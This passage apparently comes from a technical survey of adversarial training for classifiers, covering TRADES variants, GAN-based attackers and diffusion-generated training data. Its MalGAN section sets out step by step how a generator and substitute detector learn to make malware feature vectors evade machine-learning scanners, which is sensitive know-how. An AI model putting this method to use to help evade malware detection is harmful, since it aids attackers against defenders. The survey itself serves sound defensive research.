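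They also tried penalising large weights and altering the training images in several ways. None of these did significantly better than early stopping alone, but combining early stopping with unlabelled images did, reaching 59.8% on the smaller network. Larger networks also overfitted, although they reached higher peaks.

In robust overfitting, the network slowly adapts to the particular training examples, even when the inner search is strong. This differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network adapts to one weak attack and its accuracy against stronger ones can drop to zero almost at once. A fraud team with only a few thousand confirmed cases should expect robust overfitting.

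### Later versions of the loss

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, examined what the KL term does to the network during training. They proved that it produces the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses:

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k} \overline{p_j p_k}\,\Big[(o_j - o_k) - \overline{(o'_j - o'_k)}\Big]^2 \;-\; \sum_j \overline{p_j}\,\log p'_j$$

Here $o$ and $o'$ are the network's raw outputs on the clean and attacked inputs, before conversion into the probabilities $p$ and $p'$. A bar marks anything the gradient calculation treats as constant. The squared-error part acts only on the clean outputs, and the cross-entropy part only on the attacked ones.

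In the earlier example, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean input and 0.6 on the attacked input. The cross-entropy part raises the attacked output for that class, with a gradient of size 0.30, and the squared-error part lowers the clean output for it, with a gradient of size 0.16. TRADES therefore closes the gap partly by making the network less confident on clean inputs, which is probably one reason why a large $\beta$ reduces clean accuracy.

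Cui and colleagues let the squared-error part act on the attacked outputs as well. They also replaced the weights $p_j p_k$, which come from a single input, with weights based on the whole class, because a network's prediction on a hard example may be wrong and the original weights would carry that mistake into the loss. With these changes they reported the highest robust accuracy at the time on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *RegMix* (2025) also alters the KL term, using a symmetric pair of divergences between the predictions from two attacks.

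Other researchers work directly with the margin, the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compares two such methods. The simpler one, by Elsayed and colleagues, estimates the margin as the difference between the two top outputs divided by the size of that difference's gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget, that size is the sum of the gradient's absolute coordinates. For the linear fraud scorer, the estimate is 0.8 / 3 ≈ 0.27, which is exactly the break-even budget, and computing it requires no inner loop. For a network, the estimate is only approximate, because the gradient changes between the input and the boundary.

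The more elaborate method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training by Xu and colleagues, searches for the nearest boundary point step by step and gives the most weight to the inputs with the smallest margins. This requires much of the computation that the simpler estimate avoids. Its published results relied on 10 million generated training images, so they don't isolate the effect of the loss. Brooks and colleagues left those images out and added the method's components to the simpler loss one at a time.

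## GANs as the source of attacks during training

PGD runs a new search for every input, and the developer uses the result for a single weight update and then discards it. The developer can instead train a second network to turn any input into an attack on the classifier. Once trained, this network produces each attack in one pass, without a search.

A generator $G$ with weights $\theta_g$ takes an input $x$ and random noise $z$, and outputs a crafted input $G(x,z)$. Instead of searching $S(x)$ separately for each $x$, the developer looks for one set of weights that gives a high loss on average:

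$$\max_{\theta_g}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta, G(x,z), y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} J(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

The inequality holds as long as the generator's outputs stay within $S(x)$, because none of them can have a higher loss than the worst input in that set. A generator can at best match an exact search, and it will usually do worse because the same weights have to work for every input.

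Suppose a scorer blocks payments whose scaled amount is between 0.3 and 0.7, and a thief can change the amount by 0.15. A fraud at 0.4 gets through if the thief lowers it to 0.25, and a fraud at 0.6 gets through if the thief raises it to 0.75. A separate search on each payment finds both changes. A generator with mode collapse might lower every amount, which moves the second fraud to 0.45, where the scorer still blocks it. Training the scorer on that generator's output would then include no attacks that succeed by raising the amount above 0.7.

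Generators have advantages besides speed. The noise lets a generator produce many different attacks on one input, whereas PGD gets variety only from random starting points. *NAG* (2017) describes a network that turns ten random numbers into a perturbation for a 224 × 224 image. After training against seven image classifiers at once, it produced perturbations that looked very different from one another. A trained generator can also attack a system whose gradients the attacker can't see, as long as it was trained with gradients from another source.

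### How MalGAN works

In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, Hu and Tan (2017) got those gradients from a model that imitates the target. Their system, MalGAN, is a tool for attackers. They assume that a malware author knows which features a scanner uses but not its algorithm or weights, and can submit programs and see the verdicts. The features are 160 APIs, which are operating system functions that a program can call. Hu and Tan argue that an attacker could find out which features a scanner uses by swapping API names between a harmless program and a malicious one and checking whether the verdicts change.

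Each program becomes a vector of 160 ones and zeros, showing which APIs it calls. One round of training has six steps:

1. Take a batch of malware vectors $m$ and attach ten random numbers $z$, each between 0 and 1, to every vector.
2. Pass them through the generator, a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, which outputs 160 numbers $o$ between 0 and 1. Round these to get a vector $o'$ of ones and zeros.
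3. Combine the two vectors with an element-wise OR, $m' = m \mid o'$, so that a feature is on if the malware already had it or the generator added it.
4. Submit the new vectors and a batch of benign programs to the scanner, and record its verdicts.
5. Train a second network, the substitute detector, to reproduce those verdicts.
6. Update the generator so that the substitute gives its output a lower probability of being malware.

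The OR in step 3 means that the generator can add features but never remove them. Removing a call to "WriteFile", for example, might stop the malware from working.

In an example with four features, the malware is $m = (1,0,0,1)$ and the generator outputs $o = (0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.6)$. Rounding gives $o' = (0,1,0,1)$, so the crafted vector is $m' = (1,1,0,1)$, which adds the second API. Rounding has no useful gradient, so for step 6 MalGAN replaces $m'$ with the element-wise maximum of $m$ and $o$, here $(1, 0.9, 0.3, 1)$. Only the second and third values pass a gradient back to the generator, because the malware already uses the other two APIs.

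If $D(x)$ is the substitute's probability that $x$ is malware, the two losses are

$$L_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in B}\log\big(1-D(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in M}\log D(x)$$

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{m,z}\,\log D\big(\max(m,o)\big)$$

where $B$ and $M$ are the programs that the scanner called benign and malicious. The true labels play no part in $L_D$. If the scanner misses a virus, the substitute should learn to miss it too, and the generator can then exploit the same mistake. Training lowers both losses, each with respect to its own network's weights.

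$L_G$ has no penalty for the number of added features, so this threat model has no perturbation budget in the usual sense. The generator may switch on any API that the malware doesn't already use.

### What MalGAN evaded

Hu and Tan collected 180,000 programs from a program-sharing website, of which about 30% were malware. They attacked five kinds of classifier and a vote among all five. In one experiment MalGAN and the scanner trained on the same programs, and in another they had separate training sets. These are the detection rates on test malware:

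| Scanner | Shared data: original | Shared data: attacked | Separate data: original | Separate data: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38% | 0.19% | 94.95% | 0.80% |
| Decision tree | 93.98% | 0.16% | 91.97% | 2.11% |
| Logistic regression | 92.27% | 0.00% | 91.81% | 0.01% |
| Support vector machine | 93.13% | 0.00% | 92.78% | 0.00% |
| Neural network | 94.89% | 0.00% | 94.40% | 0.00% |
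| Vote of all five | 95.64% | 0.00% | 94.45% | 0.00% |

The two tree-based scanners, a decision tree and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), caught slightly more malware than the others. Hu and Tan attribute this to the structure of trees, which is harder for a neural network to imitate. Combining the scanners by vote gave no protection, because most of them were easy to imitate.

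These are results on feature vectors. A malware author would still face the inverse feature-mapping problem of turning each vector into a working program.

The attack also needs many verdicts from the detector. In the shared-data experiment, MalGAN trained on roughly 32,000 malware vectors, and each needed a new verdict on every pass through the data because the generator kept changing its output. Against the random forest, the detection rate approached zero around the fortieth pass. By then the attacker would have needed more than a million verdicts on altered malware. Someone running an antivirus program on their own computer could collect that many, but it would be much harder to get them from a bank's fraud scorer.

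### Ten rounds of retraining

An antivirus company that collects enough of these attacks can train on them. Hu and Tan retrained the random forest this way, and it then detected 100% of MalGAN's crafted malware in both the training and test sets. They then gave MalGAN access to the new forest and resumed its training. Within one pass through the data, the detection rate fell to 0%. They alternated the two kinds of retraining ten times and got the same result every time.

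They conclude that machine-learning scanners can hardly work under these conditions. A company needs a long time to collect and label new malware, while the attacker needs only a short training run once the updated scanner is public.

The experiment is strong evidence against periodically retraining on one generator's old output. Such retraining has the same weakness as the stored attack on the linear fraud scorer. The 100% result holds only for a generator that had stopped learning.

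The MalGAN paper's broader conclusion goes too far. Its experiments didn't include a scanner trained on fresh attacks throughout, and a defender could exploit MalGAN's restriction to adding features. If adding a feature to a program could never lower a scanner's score, no generator with this restriction could make a detected program undetected. Such a scanner might miss more ordinary malware, because it couldn't treat the use of any API as evidence that a program is harmless.

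Dunmore et al. (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Malware Detection*, describe MalGAN as widespread, with numerous variants. *IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense* (2025) reports retraining an Android malware detector on attacks from one variant. Benign and malicious apps overlapped heavily in a two-dimensional plot of the retrained model's internal features, but the model's accuracy fell only slightly. The paper infers that the model had learned more complex decision boundaries. The overlap is weak evidence for this, because a two-dimensional plot can hide a separation that exists in the full set of features. Retraining the generator against the new detector, as Hu and Tan did, would be a better test.

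### The same procedure with three different GANs

In *Mal-D2GAN*, Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025) repeated the retraining experiment with MalGAN and two of its variants. Mal-LSGAN uses different activation functions and a least-squares loss, which penalises the squared distance between a detector's output and its target. Dunmore et al. describe two proposals to use this loss in MalGAN to reduce mode collapse.

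Mal-D2GAN also uses a least-squares loss and adds a second detector. The first detector still imitates the scanner's verdicts, while the second learns to distinguish real benign programs from the generator's output, regardless of those verdicts. The combined training loss weights the two detectors equally, and the generator is trained to get a benign score from the pair. This favors vectors that both evade the scanner and resemble real benign programs.

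After retraining, every scanner detected 100% of the attacks it had trained on. Hoang and colleagues then retrained the GANs and measured the detection rates again:

| Retrained scanner | MalGAN | Mal-LSGAN | Mal-D2GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 16.96% | 100% | 0.29% |
| Decision tree | 36.90% | 20.07% | 0.88% |
| AdaBoost | 20.72% | 14.37% | 0.00% |
| Gradient boosting | 43.61% | 100% | 0.00% |
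| Nearest neighbours | 87.29% | 11.14% | 14.66% |

A company would report perfect detection if it tested its retrained random forest only with Mal-LSGAN, but almost none if it used Mal-D2GAN instead. The forests in the three columns probably weren't identical, since their detection rates on unaltered malware also differed in the earlier tests, though only by a few points. The 100% detection rate is much more likely to come from a failure in the generator's training than from a robust scanner.

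No GAN was the strongest against every scanner. Mal-LSGAN was the weakest against the random forest but the strongest against nearest neighbours, which classifies a program by the most similar ones in its training data. Running several GANs and reporting the lowest detection rate is safer than picking one in advance, although a stronger attack might lower the rate further.

The comparison also exaggerates how much better the newer methods are. Hoang and colleagues probably undertrained their version of MalGAN. Before any retraining, a random forest detected 31.80% of the test malware altered by their MalGAN, compared with 0.19% in Hu and Tan's experiment. Hoang and colleagues had 20,000 programs instead of 180,000, and they trained for 20 passes, about half as many as Hu and Tan's MalGAN took to bring detection close to zero.

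Hoang and colleagues present Mal-D2GAN as a way to make detectors more robust, but their experiments measure only how well it evades detection. They also cite an Android experiment in which a GAN called AAGAN fooled a detector in 99% of cases at first and in 89% after five rounds of retraining, an improvement too small to be of much use.

### A learned attacker compared with a search for each input

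MalGAN looks far stronger than per-input search in Hu and Tan's own comparison. For the search, they adapted a method by Grosse and colleagues that adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that most increases the chance that the malware is classified as benign. Grosse and colleagues had full access to the neural networks they attacked, and between 40% and 84% of their crafted malware evaded detection. Hu and Tan had to run the search on a substitute for the random forest, and the forest still detected 90.96% of the test malware.

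Hu and Tan attribute this partly to the limited power of gradient methods, but the substitute seems to be the larger problem. It had learned from the original programs, so it predicted the forest's verdicts poorly once the search had added several features. When they retrained it on the current attacks at every step, detection fell to 46.18% on the training malware but stayed at 90.12% on the test malware. MalGAN's substitute is constantly given the detector's verdicts on the kinds of vectors its generator is producing. The experiment therefore compares two substitutes as much as it compares a generator with a search. It doesn't contradict the inequality above, which assumes that the generator and the search attack the same loss.

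Results on tabular data are closer to what the inequality predicts. *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (2024) adapts four generative models to produce attacks, but only one, AdvWGAN, had consistently high success rates. The strongest attack in 9 of 12 cases was MOEVA, a genetic search that works on each input separately. Gradient attacks performed poorly on two datasets, where they raised the error rate by at most 11% and AdvWGAN was the second strongest attack. Adding a layer that repairs outputs that break the rules of the data improved the generators' success.

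A generator can be a weaker attacker than per-sample optimisation and still produce better training data. *REPLICANT* (2026) studies this for malware, with a learned attack policy instead of a GAN. It compares classifiers hardened on attacks collected while the policy was training with classifiers hardened on attacks from per-sample optimisation. All the attacks were white-box. The classifiers trained on the policy's attacks generalised better to an attacker that neither group had trained on, which the paper attributes to the greater diversity of the policy's attacks. Training on them also lowered initial performance, although most classifiers then did mildly better as malware drifted over time.

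An exhaustive search on each input is still the better way to test a finished system, where it is possible. In training, wide coverage may be worth having somewhat weaker attacks. REPLICANT's result is for malware. A collapsed generator would lose the advantage because its attacks would no longer be diverse.

### Generative Adversarial Trainer

MalGAN's scanner stays fixed while the generator learns. Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, trained the attacker and the classifier together. Their generator receives the gradient $\Delta$ of the classifier's probability for the correct class, taken with respect to the image's pixels, and outputs a perturbation $G(\Delta)$. Its loss is

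$$L_G = F(x + G(\Delta))_y + c_g\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2$$

where $F(\cdot)_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class. The first term rewards perturbations that lower this probability, and the second penalises large ones. There is no fixed budget. Lee and colleagues had to tune $c_g$ carefully, because a low value produced huge perturbations and a high value produced none. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) describes a stricter design in which the generator's last layer limits every perturbation to the budget.

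The classifier minimises the average of its ordinary loss on the clean image and on the attacked one:

$$L_F = \tfrac{1}{2}J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}J(\theta, x + G(\Delta), y)$$

The two networks take turns updating, one update at a time. Lee and colleagues argue that a generator can improve on the fast gradient method because it can make small changes to images that are easy to misclassify and larger changes to those that are harder to misclassify.

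Their clearest result is higher accuracy on clean images. Over 50 runs on CIFAR-10, a deliberately small network averaged 77.5% with ordinary training, 78.1% with the fast gradient sign method and 80.3% with the generator. On CIFAR-100, the generator raised accuracy from 44.3% with ordinary training to 50.4%.

The evidence on robustness is much weaker. The tests used a one-step gradient attack limited in ℓ2 norm, computed either on the network itself or on another network and then transferred. The GAN-trained classifier did better than one trained with the fast gradient sign method, but it wasn't tested with PGD or compared with PGD training, which Mądry and colleagues published in the same year. These tests therefore can't rule out catastrophic overfitting.

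The speed advantage also largely disappears. Training with the generator took three to four times as long as with the fast gradient method, which needs about two gradient calculations per batch, one for the attack and one for the weight update. The same computation would allow roughly five to seven steps of PGD per batch. The classifier's gradient still has to be calculated because the generator takes it as input, and the generator has to be updated too.

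*Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) uses the generator only to choose the attack's starting point. A lightweight network takes the clean image and its gradient and outputs this starting point, then an ordinary gradient step completes the attack. The paper reports that this avoids catastrophic overfitting and gives robustness comparable to PGD training. The defence relies less on the generator because the gradient step still searches for a harmful change to each image.

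### Rob-GAN: generated images, PGD attacks

In Liu and Hsieh's *Rob-GAN*, the attacks come from PGD, not the generator. PGD attacks the real images before the discriminator sees them, while the generator turns noise and a class label into new images. Liu and Hsieh wanted to reduce the large difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. PGD training protects the area around each training image, and they hoped generated images would extend this protection to other areas.

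The discriminator has two outputs: one predicts whether an image is real or generated, and the other predicts its class. Let $L_S$ be the average log-probability of the correct real-or-generated label, and let $L_{C1}$ and $L_{C2}$ be the average log-probabilities of the correct class on real and generated images, respectively. The discriminator maximises $L_S + L_{C1}$, and the generator maximises $L_{C2} - L_S$. Earlier GANs of this type also trained the discriminator to classify generated images, which gave it unhelpful gradients whenever those images were bad.

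After joint training, Liu and Hsieh keep the class output and fine-tune it on PGD attacks against both kinds of image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} J(\theta, x', y)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} J(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight on generated images. The comparison with PGD training used the same network architecture. Liu and Hsieh scaled pixels from −1 to 1, so the CIFAR-10 budgets below are half as large on the usual scale from 0 to 1:

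| Budget on the −1 to 1 scale | PGD training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 81.45% | 81.10% |
| 0.02 | 69.15% | 70.41% |
| 0.04 | 53.74% | 57.43% |
| 0.08 | 23.58% | 30.25% |

The improvement grows with the budget, and clean accuracy barely falls. The largest budget is about 10/255. On a 143-class subset of ImageNet, Rob-GAN also raised clean accuracy from 20.05% to 32.4%, and accuracy at a budget of 0.02 from 12.52% to 19.1%.

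PGD was the only attack in these tests. Liu and Hsieh expected other gradient attacks to give the same results, but they didn't check. Early stopping alone might also have recovered part of the gain.

Adversarial training also helped the GAN. A robust discriminator's output doesn't change after a tiny change to an image, so the generator has to make larger improvements to fool it. On the ImageNet subset, Rob-GAN's generator beat a leading GAN on a standard measure of image quality after only 25 passes over the smaller images and 50 over the larger ones.

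### GanDef: hiding the attack from a discriminator

Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *GanDef*, dispensed with the image generator too. PGD supplies the attacks, and the discriminator sees only the classifier's raw outputs, called logits. Its job is to guess whether they came from a clean image or an attacked one. The classifier tries to give the right label while making that guess difficult:

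$$\min_C \max_D\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_C(z \mid x)\big] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_D(s \mid z)\big]$$

In this objective, $z$ stands for the logits, and $s$ records whether the image was clean or attacked. The first term is the classifier's ordinary loss, and the second is the discriminator's loss, weighted by $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives ordinary adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. If the discriminator can do no better than chance, the logits contain no information about whether the image was attacked.

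The first version's accuracy fluctuated badly during training. Liu and colleagues traced this to an overly strong penalty and made training more stable by applying the penalty only to attacked images in the classifier's loss.

They tested with the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it, and PGD. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean images | Fast gradient sign method | PGD, 20 steps |
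|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks only | 82.06% | 56.18% | 48.33% |
| Clean images and PGD attacks | 83.70% | 52.21% | 43.48% |
| GanDef | 84.05% | 54.14% | 45.62% |
| GanDef-Comb | 63.97% | 87.61% | 73.56% |

Against PGD attacks, GanDef scores 2.7 points lower than training on PGD attacks alone, but it scores 2 points higher on clean images. It also scores about 2 points higher against PGD than the method in the second row, which uses the same mixture of images without a discriminator, so the discriminator seems to help a little.

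GanDef-Comb keeps the discriminator after training and uses it to detect attacks that the classifier mislabels. Its score of 73.56% counts detected attacks as well as correct labels, so it doesn't measure robust accuracy as the other rows do. It also loses 20 points on clean images, presumably because the discriminator wrongly flags many of them.

Liu and colleagues calculate that GanDef-Comb has the highest overall accuracy once more than 41.7% of inputs are attacks. Few systems are attacked nearly that often. If 1% of inputs were 20-step PGD attacks, GanDef-Comb would score about 64.1% overall, and the network trained only on PGD attacks would score 81.7%. A higher threshold for the discriminator would narrow the difference. The tests also used attacks built to increase the classifier's loss, whereas an attacker who knew about the discriminator would try to fool both networks.

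### How widely security researchers use GANs

GANs are now common in security research, though mostly for other purposes. Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, review defensive work, and their revised version covers January 2021 to June 2026. They found 289 relevant publications:

| Main use of the GAN | Publications |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies and threats | 200 |
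| Adding training examples, especially of rare attacks | 44 |
| Hardening a model against crafted inputs | 21 |
| Protecting privacy in shared data | 14 |
| Deception, testing or recovery | 7 |
| Adapting a model to a new setting | 3 |

Only 7% of the publications were mainly about hardening. This figure excludes work that only generates attacks, so it understates how often researchers use GANs for attacks.

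In 196 of the 289 publications, the main threat condition was general or unspecified. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues also found that 45% of the publications stopped at an offline proof of concept and that none demonstrated sustained use in a working system.

Of the 231 publications with original experiments, nearly 90% compared their system with something else, but only 31 removed or replaced components to see which ones mattered, a test that can show whether the GAN itself was responsible for the results. GanDef's comparison with the same training mixture minus the discriminator is an example. Only 16 publications reported repeated runs, which matter especially for GANs because the outcome can depend on the random starting weights. Only 17 had made code, data or other materials public.

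To compare results across publications, Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues identified 150 candidate pairs that used the same dataset and measure. No pair matched in both preprocessing and train-test split, so they did not calculate an average effect. Their review also has a large gap in coverage because they could not obtain 410 of the 718 reports they wanted to read in full.

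## Diffusion-generated data as extra training examples

The most successful use of generative models in adversarial training divides the work as Rob-GAN does, but uses a diffusion model instead of a GAN. The diffusion model produces ordinary labelled pictures of cats and trucks, which the developer adds to the training set. Only PGD attacks the classifier during training, using both the generated and the real images.

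### Why robust training needs more data

Small errors in what a classifier has learned do much more harm under attack than on ordinary inputs. Suppose a linear fraud scorer takes in 1,000 fields unrelated to fraud, and chance patterns in the training data have given each one a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If the fields vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their effects mostly cancel on an ordinary payment and shift the score by about 0.3 (0.01 times the square root of 1,000). An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can change every field by up to 0.3 in its harmful direction, which shifts the score by as much as 3. More training data shrinks the chance weights, which helps robust accuracy far more than clean accuracy.

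Neural networks show a similar pattern. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on only the 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images. By the end of training, its robust accuracy was nearly 60 percentage points higher on the training images than on the test images. They link this robust overfitting to the common view that CIFAR-10 is too small for robust learning.

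A diffusion model can help even when it has seen only the same 50,000 images as the classifier. It can't add information that those images lack, but it probably learns much more about how they vary, because it has to remove noise from them. A large classifier can predict the labels of its training set just by memorising them. The diffusion model's samples then give PGD new images to perturb.

Extra real data still helps when it is used to train the generator. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, robust accuracy rose from 21.6% to 23.4% when Wang and colleagues added images from a diffusion model trained on that dataset alone. It reached 31.3% when the diffusion model was trained on the much larger ImageNet. A generator fitted to a bank's 100 confirmed frauds is therefore unlikely to produce a kind of fraud that resembles none of them.

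### The recipe

To train with one million generated images, Wang and colleagues used these steps:

1. Take a diffusion model that has learned from the real training images and their classes. They used a published one called EDM, short for "elucidating diffusion model".
2. Generate 5 million images by requesting each class. The requested class becomes the label.
3. Score the images with an ordinarily trained classifier and keep the highest-scoring 20% in each class.
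4. Fill every training batch with 30% real images and 70% generated ones.
5. Attack the batch with PGD and update the weights using the TRADES loss with $\beta = 5$.
6. Keep a running average of the weights throughout training, and use the averaged network at the end.

For larger collections, they skip the filtering in step 3 and lower the share of real images to 20%. Some earlier recipes generated images without specifying a class and then labeled them with a classifier. In a direct comparison, specifying the class gave 63.35% robust accuracy and labeling with a classifier gave 62.45%.

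One pass through the data still uses 50,000 images. At the 30% setting, 15,000 of them are real and 35,000 are generated. A pass therefore takes no longer than before, however many images the developer has generated.

### From 55% to 72% on CIFAR-10

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) collects results at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. WRN stands for WideResNet, a family of image networks, and the two numbers in each model's name give its depth and width. ViT stands for vision transformer.

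| Generated images | Network | Passes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 50 million, with representation alignment | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

It would be easy to read this table as the effect of more data, but the network and the length of training change too. Wang and colleagues isolated the amount of data by training WRN-28-10 for 400 passes each time:

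| Generated images | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first million generated images add 9 points and eliminate robust overfitting, while the next 49 million add only about 1 point. Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the network's limited capacity. Another, simpler reason is that training draws only 14 to 16 million generated images in 400 passes, so it never uses most of the 50 million.

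Longer training accounts for most of the rise from 63.35% to 67.31%, and the large collection of generated images is useful mainly because it allows much longer training. With 20 million generated images and a larger batch size, going from 400 to 2,400 passes raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 passes lowered the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

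The next rise comes largely from using a larger network. With 50 million images, WRN-28-10 reached only 67.17% after 1,600 passes, while the much larger WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% after 2,000 passes. The vision transformer scored slightly higher, at 71.31%.

### Representation alignment

The last row of the CIFAR-10 table uses the diffusion model a second time, during the classifier's training. A network's representation of an image is the list of numbers in one of its inner layers. Huang and colleagues train the classifier so that its representation of an attacked image matches the diffusion model's representation of the clean one:

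$$L = L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(h(x')),\; r(x_t, y)\big)$$

$L_{\text{AT}}$ is the adversarial training loss, here TRADES, and $h(x')$ is the classifier's representation of the attacked image. A small network $g$, trained along with the classifier, converts $h(x')$ to the form the diffusion model uses. The diffusion model, whose weights stay fixed, receives the label $y$ and a lightly noised copy of the clean image, $x_t$, and $r(x_t, y)$ is its representation. The cosine is 1 when the two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With $\lambda = 1.2$, raising the cosine from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.36.

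The developer discards $g$ and the diffusion model after training, so the classifier runs as fast as one trained without them. Training on CIFAR-10 takes about 4% longer.

Alignment helps most when data is scarce. Without generated images, it raised the robust accuracy of WRN-34-10 from 55.27% to 57.71% and its clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. With one million generated images and 400 passes, it raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 only from 63.35% to 64.09%. Doubling the passes instead gave a similar robust accuracy, 63.96%, but lower clean accuracy than alignment.

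Huang and colleagues also tested whether any representation learned from noisy images would help. They trained a classifier with the same design as the diffusion model's encoder on noisy images and aligned to its representations instead. Robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the result with no alignment. Training collapsed when they used representations from any of three other widely used pretrained networks, even at much lower values of $\lambda$. These results are decent evidence that the denoising objective itself matters.

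The diffusion model's representations are not robust enough to use on their own. Earlier researchers trained a small classifier on top of them and reported 46.0% robust accuracy, but that defence relied on random noise at test time. An attack that averages over the noise reduced the accuracy to 17.3%.

### Why the generated images help

Wang and colleagues credit image quality. They measure it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are closer. They varied it by changing the number of denoising steps:

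| Denoising steps | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% |

Training with bad generated images scores 5 or 6 points lower than training with good ones, but still higher than training with none. The difference between 10 and 20 steps is only half a point.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the quality of generated images may not be the most important factor. They found the directions along which a classifier's representations vary most, and counted how many it needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. WRN-28-10 needed 14 after adversarial training on real images and 11 after training with generated ones, so generated images lowered the rank of its features. They connect this to an earlier finding that diffusion-generated images are easier to classify than real ones. Easier examples may steer the network towards a few dependable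 features. Alignment raised the count instead, from 14 to 42 without generated images and from 11 to 15 with them.

This idea is interesting, but a drop from 14 to 11 in one kind of network is weak evidence for it. Nobody in this comparison varied how easy the images were while holding their quality fixed. Wang and colleagues also interpreted their own results differently, inferring that some generated images are hard to classify robustly because accuracy on the training images fell as they added generated ones. Both interpretations could be true, since an image can be easy to classify when clean and hard under attack. Training accuracy would also fall because the network sees each image fewer times and can't memorise it.

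### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach can go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, at seven levels of image quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{u}} + \frac{B}{D^{v}} + E$$

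$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. $B$ and $E$ also depend on FID, so better images make extra data more useful and lower $E$, the floor that remains with unlimited parameters and data.

The formula gives the best way to split a given amount of computation between a larger network and more images. With good images, the best network size $N$ grows as computation to the power 0.48, and the best number of images $D$ grows as computation to the power 0.52. With 100 times more computation, the best network is therefore about 9 times larger and is trained on about 11 times more images.

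By this standard, Wang and colleagues' best network was too large for its data. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third the size on more images and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. A larger run, with 300 million generated images, reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. A model trained on generated images alone reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

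Ordinary training data seems to help less against other kinds of attack. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models against black-box attacks with no norm limit. They found that using ten times more data lowered the attack success rate by about 3 points, while making the model ten times larger lowered it by about 13.

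The fitted formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024. That is nearly a billion times the computation used for the 73.71% model, so the estimate is a very large extrapolation.

The plateau also depends partly on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler power law with no floor. For the same set of images, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, which is below the 0.56 minimum in the formula with a floor. The practical conclusion that scaling alone takes too much compute is much better supported than the exact limit.

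### The human comparison

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the attacked images for independent evidence of a ceiling. AutoAttack made their best model misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labeled about 64% of those 2,629 correctly on average, and GPT-4 labeled 44% correctly. Assuming that people would label the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

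An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 were invalid. Some showed no clear object, but in 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, because the attack had in effect turned the object into a different animal or vehicle. A budget of 8/255 can therefore change what a small picture shows, and it makes little sense to mark the model wrong in those cases.

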